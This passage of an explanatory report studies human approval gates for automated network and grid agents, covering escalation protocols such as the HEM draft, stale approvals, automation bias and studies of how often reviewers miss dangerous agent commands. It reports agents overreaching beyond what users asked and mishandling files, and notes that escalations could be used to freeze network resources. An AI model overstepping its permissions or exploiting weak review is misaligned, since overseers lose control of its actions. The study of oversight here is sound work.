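Better budgeting would not have helped with most of the unwarned blackouts. In six of the seven, the last alarm came only ten minutes ahead, often because the opponent had just disconnected a high-voltage line. An agent can't warn of such a failure half an hour ahead unless it checks beforehand what would happen if that line were lost. Marot and colleagues tested this idea with simple alarm rules on 24 month-long scenarios that no agent completed. An agent that took no action warned successfully in 14 scenarios when its rule considered only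 current overloads, and in 21 when the rule also simulated the loss of a line. For a more capable agent, the numbers were 10 and 13. It could fix the obvious problems itself, so many of its alarms were unnecessary, and the remaining failures were harder to foresee. A human gate may face the same difficulty as the automation behind it improves.

Training models to forecast when an agent will fail is one possible answer to the limits of human review. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) examined the failures of three agents in a related simulated grid. The researchers sorted the failures into five groups with distinct causes and trained models to forecast them. Of the five model types tested, one built from decision trees did best.

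### From a budget to a price

The 2022 competition turned to a grid with more renewable energy, and the organisers repeated it in 2023 with a new test of whether agents knew their limits. Agents now sent *alerts* about particular lines, warning that they might not cope if the opponent disconnected one. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* scores each attack once, according to whether the agent had sent an alert beforehand and whether the grid survived the next hour:

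| | Grid survives | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Alert sent | −1 | +2 |
| No alert | +1 | −10 |

This scoring penalizes needless alerts but sets no attention budget. If p is the probability of a blackout after an attack, an alert scores 3p − 1 on average and silence scores 1 − 11p. The agent should therefore send an alert when p is above one in seven, or about 14 percent.

A limit on the number of alerts keeps the operator from being overwhelmed on a bad day, but it can leave the agent unable to ask for help that same day. If there is instead a penalty for each alert, the agent can ask whenever the risk justifies it, but nothing limits how many alerts arrive together. A control room might reasonably combine the two, with a penalty that rises as the queue gets longer.

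RTE (2023) weighted the final result 25 percent on the alert score, 60 percent on operation and 15 percent on the use of renewable energy. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the entrant Artelys, gives the company's total as 64.96 and the runner-up's as 64.11. The runner-up did better on both operation and renewables, so Artelys led because of its higher alert score, 61.13 against 48.97. However, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) ranks a team it calls LJN first and Artelys second.

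### Choosing cases when review time is fixed

If operators can't review every doubtful case, they should review those where a review saves the most per minute. In the earlier cost example, an unsafe action costs 100 and refusing a safe one costs 5. A perfect review then saves the smaller of 100p and 5(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. Take three cases:

| Probability of harm | Saving from a review | Review time | Saving per minute |
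|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.0 | 2 minutes | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 4.75 | 5 minutes | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 3.5 | 10 minutes | 0.35 |

The quick review comes first even though it saves the least in total. But if the operator has only five minutes, they should take the second case, because the quick review takes two minutes and the remaining three are not enough for either of the others.

Cases arrive one at a time, so the system has to decide whether to use the operator's time now or save it for a more important case later. One solution is to raise the assumed penalty for each review during busy hours, narrowing the range of risks worth reviewing until the expected number of reviews fits the time available.

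Liu and colleagues studied a similar problem in which the limit was on fetching data rather than on human review. They compared three ways of allocating the executor's limited capacity to fetch evidence during 2,000 decision rounds. The figures are the percentage of rounds that ended with an action released on time and under valid conditions.

| How the executor spends the allowance | Energy saving | Slice protection |
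|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 24.59% | 20.43% |
| Only on requests below a fixed risk score | 25.31% | 20.93% |
| With a risk limit that follows the daily load cycle | 25.94% | 21.34% |

The gains are small, but they required no larger allowance, and nearly half came from adjusting the limit to the time of day. The limit would be wrong for human review because it favoured low-risk requests, since verifiers were more likely to approve them. An operator's time is usually more useful on cases with something at stake.

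Researchers have also built budgets into learning to defer. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Reid and colleagues (2024) that treats deferral as repeated choices between the machine and one expert. In that earlier work, the system learns from the results as it goes and must stay within a total budget. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues instead limit the expert answers needed to train the system.

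Ordinary training of a system that routes cases to experts queries every expert on every example. With four operators and 1,000 examples at five minutes each, that would take 333 hours of operator time. DeSalvo and colleagues' method queries at most one expert per example, which would reduce the total to under 84 hours. It picks an expert at random and is more likely to query that expert if the routing rules still under consideration disagree about them. In their experiments, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary training with less than 40 percent of the queries. However, it assumes that the right answer to every training example is already known, and for network changes that someone refused, it often isn't.

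### Reducing the load

A company can also reduce operators' workload. The simplest way is to shorten reviews by showing the relevant facts on one screen. At 9 cases an hour, cutting the review time from five minutes to four would cut the average wait from 15 minutes to 6, provided the operator still read the cases properly. People tend to pay less attention as requests multiply, so a lighter load may also improve their decisions.

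Batching means saving up cases and reviewing them together. Suppose an operator reviews cell sleeps once an hour and needs three minutes for each instead of five, because the same maps and load charts are already open. Nine cases would then take 27 minutes instead of 45, but the average wait would rise from 15 minutes to about 44. That delay may be acceptable for cell sleeps, but not for commands to wake a cell or for cases whose evidence goes out of date quickly.

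Grouping lets one answer settle several similar cases. PRGA already recognises exact repeats by comparing the reason for the refusal, a summary of the network's state and the proposed action. A looser match could collect all the sleeps in doubt because of the same traffic counter. Reviewing 30 of them separately would take two and a half hours, while one check of the counter might take ten minutes. But a wrong answer would then affect 30 cells instead of one, so the system should show the operator how many cells the answer covers and let them remove any that seem different.

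In a reversible trial, the executor makes a change briefly and watches the result. It might put a cell to sleep for ten minutes and wake it if the neighbouring cells fill up. The PRGA comparison gives little support for reversible trials. No setting of Commit-Rollback passed the risk test in either task, because an unsafe action counted as unsafe even if the executor undid it. This rule is strict for a few minutes of slow service but fair for a dropped emergency call. Trials therefore make the most sense where even the worst short-term result would be minor.

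Simulating the change first avoids that risk, to the extent that the simulation is accurate. Artelys' agent simulated its actions before applying them to the grid. It also reversed its earlier changes when conditions returned to normal, so temporary fixes did not accumulate.

Promotion removes a type of action from review once its record is good enough. If a third of the 9 cases an hour were routine sleeps of one kind, promoting them would cut the operator's utilisation from 75 to 50 percent and the average wait from 15 minutes to 5. At three such cases an hour, collecting the 299 consecutive harmless results needed to show a rate of harm below 1 percent would take about 100 hours of operation.

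The record has to come from the same kind of change, which it did not at Rogers. Even then, a perfect record does not show that review is unnecessary, because operators may have kept it perfect by refusing the dangerous sleeps. A company should therefore count refusals as well as harmful results, and promote only those types that operators almost always approve for good reason.

Power grids are at an early stage of this process. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) discusses GridOptions, a tool that recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines but leaves full control to people. The paper argues for introducing such tools step by step so that operators can learn how far to trust them. It also suggests alerting operators when a tool recommends an action they have not seen before, which would help keep them from accepting it just because the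 tool's more familiar recommendations had worked.

Promotion should also be reversible. If one in twenty promoted sleeps, chosen at random, still went to the operator, the reviews would take about 45 seconds an hour. They would give the company a chance to notice if conditions had changed and put the whole type back under review.

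## What happens while the operator decides

Suppose that at 10:15 p.m. a planner proposes putting a cell near a stadium to sleep until 5:30 a.m. The load verifier approves, the service verifier cannot decide, and the executor escalates the case to the operator. The cell stays awake while the operator decides. That may take two minutes or twenty, and the network keeps changing in the meantime.

### What the operator needs to know

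A useful request for this case would contain the following:

| Item | Cell-sleep example |
|---|---|
| Action | Put the cell to sleep until 5:30 a.m.; a wake command can end the sleep early |
| Reason for escalation | The service verifier could not decide |
| Votes and evidence | Load verifier: approve, with both neighbouring cells about half full. Service verifier: undecided, with no traffic forecast for the stadium |
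| What is uncertain | Whether a crowd will leave the stadium after 10:30 p.m. |
| Deadline | 10:30 p.m. |
| If the operator approves | The company saves electricity, but the neighbouring cells may overload if a crowd appears |
| If the operator refuses | The cell stays awake all night and wastes some electricity |
| If nobody answers | The same as a refusal |

The reason for escalation is easy to leave out, because the executor needs only the word "undecided" to route the case. But an operator who isn't given the reason might spend five minutes checking the load on the neighbouring cells, which the load verifier has already checked, instead of looking up when the match ends.

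The last row shows how urgent the case is. An operator busy with a fault can safely ignore this request, but not a request to wake a cell before the morning rush. PRGA's evidence package would fill only part of the table, because it doesn't cover what happens if the operator refuses or does nothing.

### A proposed protocol for the wait

PRGA ends the automated attempt when it escalates a case, so it doesn't describe the wait. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes it in detail. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is not a standard. The IETF lists the June version as an individual submission with no publication stream, and a draft expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. The text is also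 still unsettled, and version 06 had to restore several sections missing from version 05.

In HEM, software outside the agent enforces the wait, much as PRGA's executor stands between the planner and the network. It keeps each agent session in one of five states:

| State | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | No escalation is open | The agent works normally |
| Pending | A trigger has fired and a request has gone to a person | A decision, a timeout, or the end of the agent's wider task |
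| Resolved | A valid decision has arrived | The session becomes inactive again |
| Timed out | The current person's time has run out | The next person gets the request, or a preset fallback applies |
| Chain exhausted | Nobody on the list has answered in time | The software suspends the work or ends the session |

While a case is pending, the software rejects any agent's attempt to change the object concerned, even if the company's policy would normally allow it. Agents may still read the object's state and plan their next steps. If a second trigger fires for the same object, the software adds it to the open case and sends the operator an updated request. If the agent's wider task ends during the wait, for example because the company cancels the night's energy saving, the software closes the case, ends the session and notifies anyone who received the request.

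This ban prevents an agent from working around the question, but it can also block a helpful change. If the object is the stadium cell, no agent can raise its transmitter power while the question about sleep is open. Anyone able to trigger escalations could freeze parts of the network on purpose. Sato therefore requires a limit on how often one session can escalate by reporting uncertainty.

The request goes to the first person on an ordered list. If delivery fails, the software contacts the next person immediately. If the request is delivered but the person doesn't answer within their time limit, which must be at least 60 seconds, the software has 30 seconds to notify the next. With three people and a limit of five minutes each, going through the whole list can take 16 minutes. Each person may also ask once for more time, up to the length of the original limit, which could raise the total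 to 31 minutes. In the control room described earlier, where a case waits 15 minutes on average before anyone opens it, many five-minute limits would expire because the operator was busy.

Whoever answers must choose one of six decisions:

| Decision | Effect | Cell-sleep example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The action goes ahead if policy allows it | The cell goes to sleep |
| Approve with constraints | The action goes ahead under added conditions | The cell may sleep only after midnight |
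| Redirect | The agent may take a different action instead | The planner reduces the cell's power |
| Terminate | The session ends and the agent loses its authority to act | The planner can propose nothing more in this session |
| Defer | The time limit grows and the case stays pending | The operator gets five more minutes to check the match |
| Approve with payment | The agent gets more of a resource it is running out of | Does not apply |

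The list has no option simply to refuse an action. An operator who only wants to keep the cell awake tonight would have to redirect the planner to a harmless action or end its session, which also requires a written safety reason. Sato defines a "deny" decision for two kinds of confirmation request, but notes that its place among the main decisions is unsettled. A control room using this design should add a simple refusal option, because refusing a single action is probably the operator's most common alternative to approving it.

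After the operator approves an action, the software checks the written rules again and blocks the action if a rule forbids it. Sato distinguishes the operator's decision about whether the action makes sense in this situation from the policy, which determines whether anyone may take it at all. Checking the rules after approval protects against an operator who approves too readily, but not against a rule that is wrong.

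The draft also ties each answer to a particular request. The operator's digital signature covers the case number, the decision and the time, but not the details of the action. Those are in the original request, which the software signs. Anyone who later wants to prove that a person approved putting this cell to sleep must check both signatures. If an answer arrives after the case has closed, the software rejects it and records the attempt.

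HEM's main request covers much of the first table. It contains the agent's goal, its confidence, its proposed action, the trigger, the object's current state and the time limit. It has no separate fields for verifiers' votes or the effects of refusing or waiting, so a telecom company would have to add them. Sato also forbids any service that relays the request from shortening or editing it. That prevents a messaging app from dropping a warning, but the company still has to design a screen that helps the operator find the important facts quickly.

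### What network tools still lack

Even a well-designed gate may be invisible to the rest of the control room. *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu et al., 2026) lists what current tools lack. It is also an Internet-Draft, and it describes problems for later standards to solve rather than defining a protocol.

One of these problems concerns OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does. It can record each step an agent takes, but it cannot mark a step as a high-risk action suspended until a human approves it. A dashboard built on it might show the stadium case only as a step that is taking a long time. An engineer, or another program, could mistake the pause for a crash and restart the planner.

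Some tools for building agents, such as LangGraph, can pause an agent and resume it after a person replies. But developers write these pauses into each application, and there is no common interface for managing them from outside. A company with planners from three suppliers might therefore have three separate queues, with no single place to see which case has waited longest or to reassign it.

Companies mostly use even cruder, general-purpose methods to stop an agent from outside, such as ending the program or cancelling its access key, which don't save the agent's work in a form it can resume. Wu calls for a range of responses instead: redirecting the agent, narrowing what it may do, saving its progress, suspending one task, undoing changes, and stopping it completely. For the stadium cell, suspending one task would be enough, whereas ending the whole planner could also abandon half-finished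 changes on other cells.

HEM would supply some of what Wu asks for, including a defined pending state and a fixed set of decisions. It would help a mixed network only if the suppliers adopted the same protocol, and neither draft has the authority to require this.

### When nobody answers

A designer has to decide in advance what the software does when time runs out. There are four main choices:

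| After the time limit | What happens to the proposed cell sleep | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The cell stays awake and the case closes | The planner may ask again, and any existing problem continues |
| Hold | The cell stays awake and the case stays open | The answer may be out of date when it comes |
| Return to the last good configuration | The software restores saved settings | Those settings may not suit current traffic |
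| Act | The cell goes to sleep | A doubtful action goes ahead because the operator was busy |

Refusal suits a request to put a cell to sleep, because refusing only wastes some electricity. Holding the case open makes sense if the question will still matter in the morning, such as whether to change a cell's normal sleeping hours. Under HEM, however, holding also freezes the object until someone clears the case by hand. HEM holds by default when nobody on the list answers, so one missed request at night could leave the stadium cell locked when the next day's traffic arrives.

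Returning to the last good configuration is useful when the doubtful step comes partway through a larger change. If a planner has already altered two of four neighbouring cells and the third change goes to a person, leaving the network as it is means leaving it half changed. But restoring the old settings is also a change and can fail. At Rogers, engineers couldn't restore the deleted filter remotely because the network they used to reach the routers had failed as well.

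HEM allows automatic approval after a timeout only if the policy permits the action, the designer has not classed it as high-value, and the case was escalated for some reason other than a policy requiring human judgement. If no one on the list answers, the only remaining options are to suspend the work or end the session. These rules stop an agent from getting a risky action through by waiting for the operator's shift to end. They rest on the assumption that inaction is safer.

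That assumption fails when a fault is spreading. Suppose the proposed action is to isolate a router that appears to be flooding its neighbours with bad routing information. With the earlier costs of 5 for isolating a healthy router and 100 for leaving a faulty one connected, isolation is the better fallback whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 4.8 percent. The software should therefore isolate the router unless it is confident that nothing is wrong, whereas it should refuse a cell sleep unless it is confident that the action is safe.

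A fault can spread while the system waits for the operator's answer. Suppose a real fault does 10 units of damage for each minute it spreads, isolating a healthy router does 5 units, and the chance of a real fault is 50 percent. Isolating the router immediately does 2.5 units of damage on average. Waiting does an average of 5 units per minute, even if the operator's eventual answer is always right. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if the answer comes within 30 seconds, which is half the shortest time limit that HEM allows.

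Real faults can develop this quickly. Rogers' core network began to fail within two minutes. In the power-grid competition, an overloaded line disconnected after about 15 minutes, slightly less than the 16 minutes it can take to go through an escalation list of three people.

In an earlier version of the HEM draft, Sato gives an example in which an agent's plan to reroute traffic around congestion would break a service promise to a large business customer and trigger a duty to notify a regulator. The software stops all routing changes on the congested segment and asks the engineer on duty, who allows rerouting only for other customers' traffic until the company has filed the notice. This is a sensible compromise that a simple yes or no would miss. But the congestion continues until the engineer answers, and the example doesn't include how long that takes.

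For fast faults, a designer can authorise a small protective step in advance and have the executor ask the operator about anything further. The executor might isolate one router immediately, tell the operator, and then ask whether to reroute the region's traffic. Engineers should be able to reverse the protective step even if the network is failing. The step will sometimes be wrong, because a faulty sensor can make a healthy router look dangerous. The executor therefore also needs a limit on how many routers it can isolate before a person checks its decisions.

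### Approvals that go out of date

An action can be safe when the operator reads the request and unsafe by the time they approve it. The same problem occurs between programs. AWS describes a case in its account of an outage in October 2025. Two programs were applying plans for directing traffic to one of its database services. Each checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use. One program then ran unusually slowly, and the other applied a newer plan in the meantime. When the slow program finished, it replaced the newer plan with its old one because it had not repeated its check, which was by then out of date.

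PRGA guards against this with a version check just before it releases a command. Each network resource has a number that goes up whenever its configuration changes. Suppose the number is 41 when the executor evaluates an intent. The software that passes the command to the radio equipment then compares the current number with 41. If another planner has changed the resource and the number is now 42, the software blocks the command and the original planner gets a reason for the refusal. The executor also refuses if it can't read the number. The comparison and the release form one indivisible step, so no other change can happen between them.

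Liu and colleagues tested this on software that emulates a mobile network's radio equipment. They tried 14 times to release a command after the version had changed, and 13 of those attempts were valid tests. The check refused all 13, and it allowed all 13 comparison commands, where nothing had changed. Because the check is a fixed comparison of numbers, the result is better read as a sign that the software works as intended than as an estimate of its failure rate. If failures were random, 13 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 21 percent.

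The check covers only the resources listed with the intent. If an intent to put a cell to sleep lists that cell but not its neighbours, another planner can reconfigure a neighbour without triggering a refusal. The check also detects changes in settings but not in traffic, so a crowd could fill both neighbouring cells while the operator decides without changing any version number. The executor therefore needs to recheck the load as well as the version after the operator approves.

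Refusing an outdated command leaves the job undone, and in a second experiment Liu and colleagues measured the effect of retrying immediately. A scripted controller chose among three levels of radio capacity for one user's device, picking the lowest that it predicted would deliver each transfer on time. Another program sometimes borrowed part of that capacity, which changed the version number and made the check refuse the controller's next command. The controller then either waited for its next scheduled decision or immediately read the new state, recalculated and sent one new command.

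| After a refusal | Transfers delivered on time | Median time to next accepted command | Commands per group of 9 transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next decision | 313 of 405 (77.3%) | 0.53 seconds | 55.3 |
| Recalculate and resend once | 364 of 405 (89.9%) | 0.18 seconds | 58.4 |

The immediate resend delivered 51 more transfers on time, using about 6 percent more commands. Neither method applied an outdated command. All 343 resends went through.

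No person took part in this experiment, and waiting for human approval leaves much more time for the relevant settings to change. Suppose they change at random, once every ten minutes on average. A command sent within a fifth of a second will almost never be out of date, but an approval will be out of date 39 percent of the time if it takes five minutes and 86 percent of the time if it takes 20. If each refusal sent the case back to the operator for another 20 minutes, the operator would have to approve the same sleep command about seven times on average before it went ahead.

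PRGA's 30-second limit on snapshot age would make this worse. In some of their simulations, Liu and colleagues applied that limit again at release, which would void almost any human approval. The approved action would have to return as a new intent with a fresh snapshot.

HEM locks the resource during the wait to keep the approval current. Another experiment on the same emulated equipment gives some idea of how locking affects other work. A reservation system refused any command that touched a resource while a program had exclusive use of it. Without the system, such commands went out in 66 of 72 four-minute test periods. With it, none of the 259 attempts succeeded. But the share of other requests that succeeded fell by about 8 percentage points. The system also refused 368 requests from programs that had exclusive use, because it didn't check who held the reservation. A lock held while an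 operator decides would block other work for longer. HEM's lock also covers only the object in question, so the neighbouring cells could still change.

It is usually better for the operator to approve conditions than a single command. For example, they might let the cell sleep at any time after midnight if both neighbours are less than 60 percent full. Until those conditions fail, the executor can recalculate and resend as often as necessary without asking again, as the scripted controller did. HEM's approval with constraints could carry such an answer. Setting conditions may take the operator longer because they have to think beyond the present moment, but it can replace several quicker approvals.

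### Air France 447

A cell can stay awake while the operator reads the request, but when an aircraft's automation disconnects, the crew must fly and work out what is wrong at the same time. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board when ice crystals blocked the Airbus A330's airspeed probes and the readings began to disagree. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, describes what followed.

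At 2:10:05 a.m. the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. The captain was resting outside the cockpit, and two co-pilots were at the controls. One took over and pulled the nose up while trying to correct a roll. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other said they had lost the speed readings. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but by the time the reading recovered, the aircraft was climbing and had slowed by about 50 knots.

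A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot normally has to lower the nose, but the co-pilot continued to raise it. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute. The recordings ended at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

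The flight computers had detected inconsistent airspeed readings, but according to the BEA, the crew's screens showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control mode. No message identified the airspeed measurements as the cause. The messages also changed places rapidly as new ones arrived, and reading them took attention away from flying. The crew never connected the failure to the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

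The stall warning made the situation more confusing later in the plane's fall. It stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to treat the readings as valid. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot reacted by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped.

A clearer message might not have saved the flight. One co-pilot recognised within seconds that the speeds were missing, and the BEA also points to poor preparation for stalls at high altitude. But investigators found that other crews had also repeatedly failed to apply the airspeed procedure in similar incidents, and that some had treated stall warnings as false alarms. The aircraft's designers and the airline had relied on pilots to recognise a fault that the computers had detected but did not name.

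When a human gate holds back a command to put one cell to sleep, the rest of the network keeps running and the operator has time to think. It is much more dangerous for a network controller to shut itself down during a spreading fault and leave an engineer with hundreds of alarms. If the controller shut down because two traffic counters disagreed, the engineer should see that disagreement first, along with the procedure for the fault and a list of the automatic protections that are no longer working.

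## How well people judge the cases they are handed

A clear request and enough time to answer it help only if the operator then decides better than the software would have alone. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave reasons to doubt that this happens by default. Writing mainly about process plants, she pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator the ones they couldn't work out how to automate. The remaining work is often the hardest part of the old job, and the operator gets less practice at it.

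Lack of practice weakens both skill and knowledge. An experienced plant operator changes a setting smoothly with a few actions, while someone out of practice overshoots and makes the process swing back and forth. People also recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

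A human gate divides the work the same way. The executor handles the easy cell-sleep decisions, and the operator gets the ones a verifier could not decide. Bainbridge's paper presents an argument without experiments, but researchers have since measured several of the problems she described.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it independently. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error: following incorrect advice, and missing a problem that the software did not flag. A request at a human gate usually contains advice, labeled or not, because the planner has proposed the action and one of the verifiers may have approved it.

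Wrong suggestions from an automated system can greatly reduce people's accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Moderately experienced radiologists did little better than inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, at 24.8 percent.

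The error rate of even the most experienced group tripled. Other studies point to a smaller effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgement 26 percent more likely. The opening run of correct suggestions may help explain the difference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. A telecom company that introduces a gate with a few weeks of easy cases might therefore train its operators to approve.

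AI advice that is sometimes wrong can still improve people's accuracy overall. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. If those effects stayed the same at every level of reliability, the feedback would help overall whenever the AI was right more than about 26 percent of the time. For students, whose accuracy fell by 9.6 points after incorrect feedback, the AI would have to be right more than about 42 percent of the time. But a human gate selects the cases on which the software is least reliable, so recommendations that help on average may reduce accuracy on those cases.

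People also reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 percent of trials and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than that. An operator who did the same at a human gate would keep idle cells awake when the system correctly recommended putting them to sleep.

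Asking operators whether they trust the system does not reliably show which mistake they make. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, clinicians reported trusting incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

### Losing track of the automation

Situational awareness is a person's understanding of what a system is doing, what that means and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this awareness. An operator who turns to an escalated case from other work has to build it while the case waits. The crew of Air France 447 similarly had to build it while flying the aircraft.

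People handed a case also need to judge whether the automation still works. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. In the experiment, its accuracy fell from 90 percent on the first ten recordings to 60 percent on the second ten, 50 percent on the third ten and zero on the last ten.

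Participants' accuracy fell from 81 to 58 percent. As the AI got worse, they outperformed it, so they were catching some of its errors, but they did worse than people who judged the same recordings without it. Only six of the 48 participants reported noticing the decline, rising to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

Half of the participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's. The accuracy of those first answers stayed about the same throughout, but participants became less confident in them, and this confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. The study is limited because the AI failed unusually fast and because the researchers also mismatched the sound and picture in the last ten recordings, which may have caused some of the confusion.

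A network operator who sees one escalated case at a time would have difficulty noticing if a traffic counter froze and the load verifier's votes became unreliable. Software that compares recent votes with later outcomes is better placed to detect this. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers, who can track an AI's results over many patients, should share responsibility for detecting its failures.

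### Rare dangers among harmless requests

Bainbridge cited experiments since Mackworth (1950) to argue that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. A human gate partly avoids this problem because it calls operators when they are needed, so they don't have to keep watching. But the problem returns if nearly every call is a false alarm. With the costs used earlier to set the threshold, the gate should send a perfect reviewer any intent with more than a 1 percent chance of doing harm, and near that limit 99 of every 100 cases are harmless. *Trusting the Tool* lists false alarms as a frequent reason people stop using an automated aid. The equivalent at a gate is that operators approve intents without reading them.

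Anthropic measured how often people miss this kind of danger. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. By the earlier cost comparison, a reviewer who missed dangers this often would not be worth asking at any level of risk.

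Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Of the 116 it let through, people caught six, or about 5 percent, which is well below their rate on the commands as a whole. This illustrates Bainbridge's irony, since the cases that the software misses can also be harder for people. However, Anthropic published the result to support making the classifier the default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. They also weren't told when a particular prompt was doubtful, whereas a human gate can give reviewers that information.

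People caught more in two experiments where a higher proportion of requests were unsafe. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each received 12 requests, six of them unsafe. The table shows the results for ordinary approval prompts.

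| Study | Unsafe requests | Share of unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 14% |

Detection was lowest where danger was rarest, as the older work on attention predicts. But the studies used different people, tasks and dangers, so the comparison is only suggestive. The decline within Anthropic's sessions could be due to tiredness, boredom or a long run of harmless prompts, which would all look the same in its data.

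Sending operators fewer cases may not make them review each one more carefully. Yan also tested a version in which participants first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The average number of prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of the agent's overreaching actions that went through rose from 40 to 60 percent. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved at least 58 percent of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment could not establish the cause.

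### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a rate of 93 percent. Yet users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent asks them to approve, perhaps because a plan describes a whole course of action, which may be easier to judge than a single command. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but they show that users don't approve everything by reflex.

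Experienced users also oversee agents differently from new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's analysis of how people used Claude Code up to early 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions rose too, from about 5 to 9 percent of the agent's steps. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving each step and instead watching for trouble. The differences could also arise because people who dislike giving the agent freedom stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

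Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. The paper's example is a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains.

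None of this makes a high approval rate proof of careless review. Three very different situations all produce a rate of 97 percent:

| Unsafe requests per 100 | What the reviewer does | Approved | Unsafe requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Refuses every unsafe request and no safe ones | 97 | 0 |
| 20 | Refuses 3 of the unsafe requests and no safe ones | 97 | 17 |
| 0 | Refuses 3 safe requests by mistake | 97 | 0 |

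The second reviewer is failing badly and the third is only getting in the way. To tell them apart, a company needs to know how many requests were unsafe, which the approval rate doesn't show. For the same reason, a high approval rate is not evidence that the planner is good.

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a small deployment in which a trading agent manages simulated money at live market prices and proposes changes to its own trading rules. Some proposals come from chats with Zhang, who operates the agent, and others from a review the agent runs each night. Over five weeks, the chats produced 57 proposals. Zhang approved 53 and rejected one, an approval rate of 98 percent among those decided, and newer drafts replaced the other three. Many of Zhang's doubts had probably come up in the chats, before the formal request for approval.

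Zhang was stricter with the nightly proposals. For the first two and a half weeks these also needed approval, and Zhang rejected two of six. Both would have bought more shares after a price rise. Zhang believed that the semiconductor industry moves in cycles and preferred to wait for prices to fall, a judgement that none of the software checks included. Nobody can say whether it was right. These two and the one from the chats were the only rejections in the whole period, and the software's integrity checks rejected nothing.

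For the next five weeks the nightly changes took effect without approval. The agent made 56 changes, which added 19 rules, and Zhang later removed 11 of them, typically after about eight days. Later reversals are worth counting alongside approvals because they can reflect doubts that an operator didn't have, or had no chance to form, when the change was made, though removing a rule doesn't prove that it was bad. The evidence comes from one person who built the system and risked no real money.

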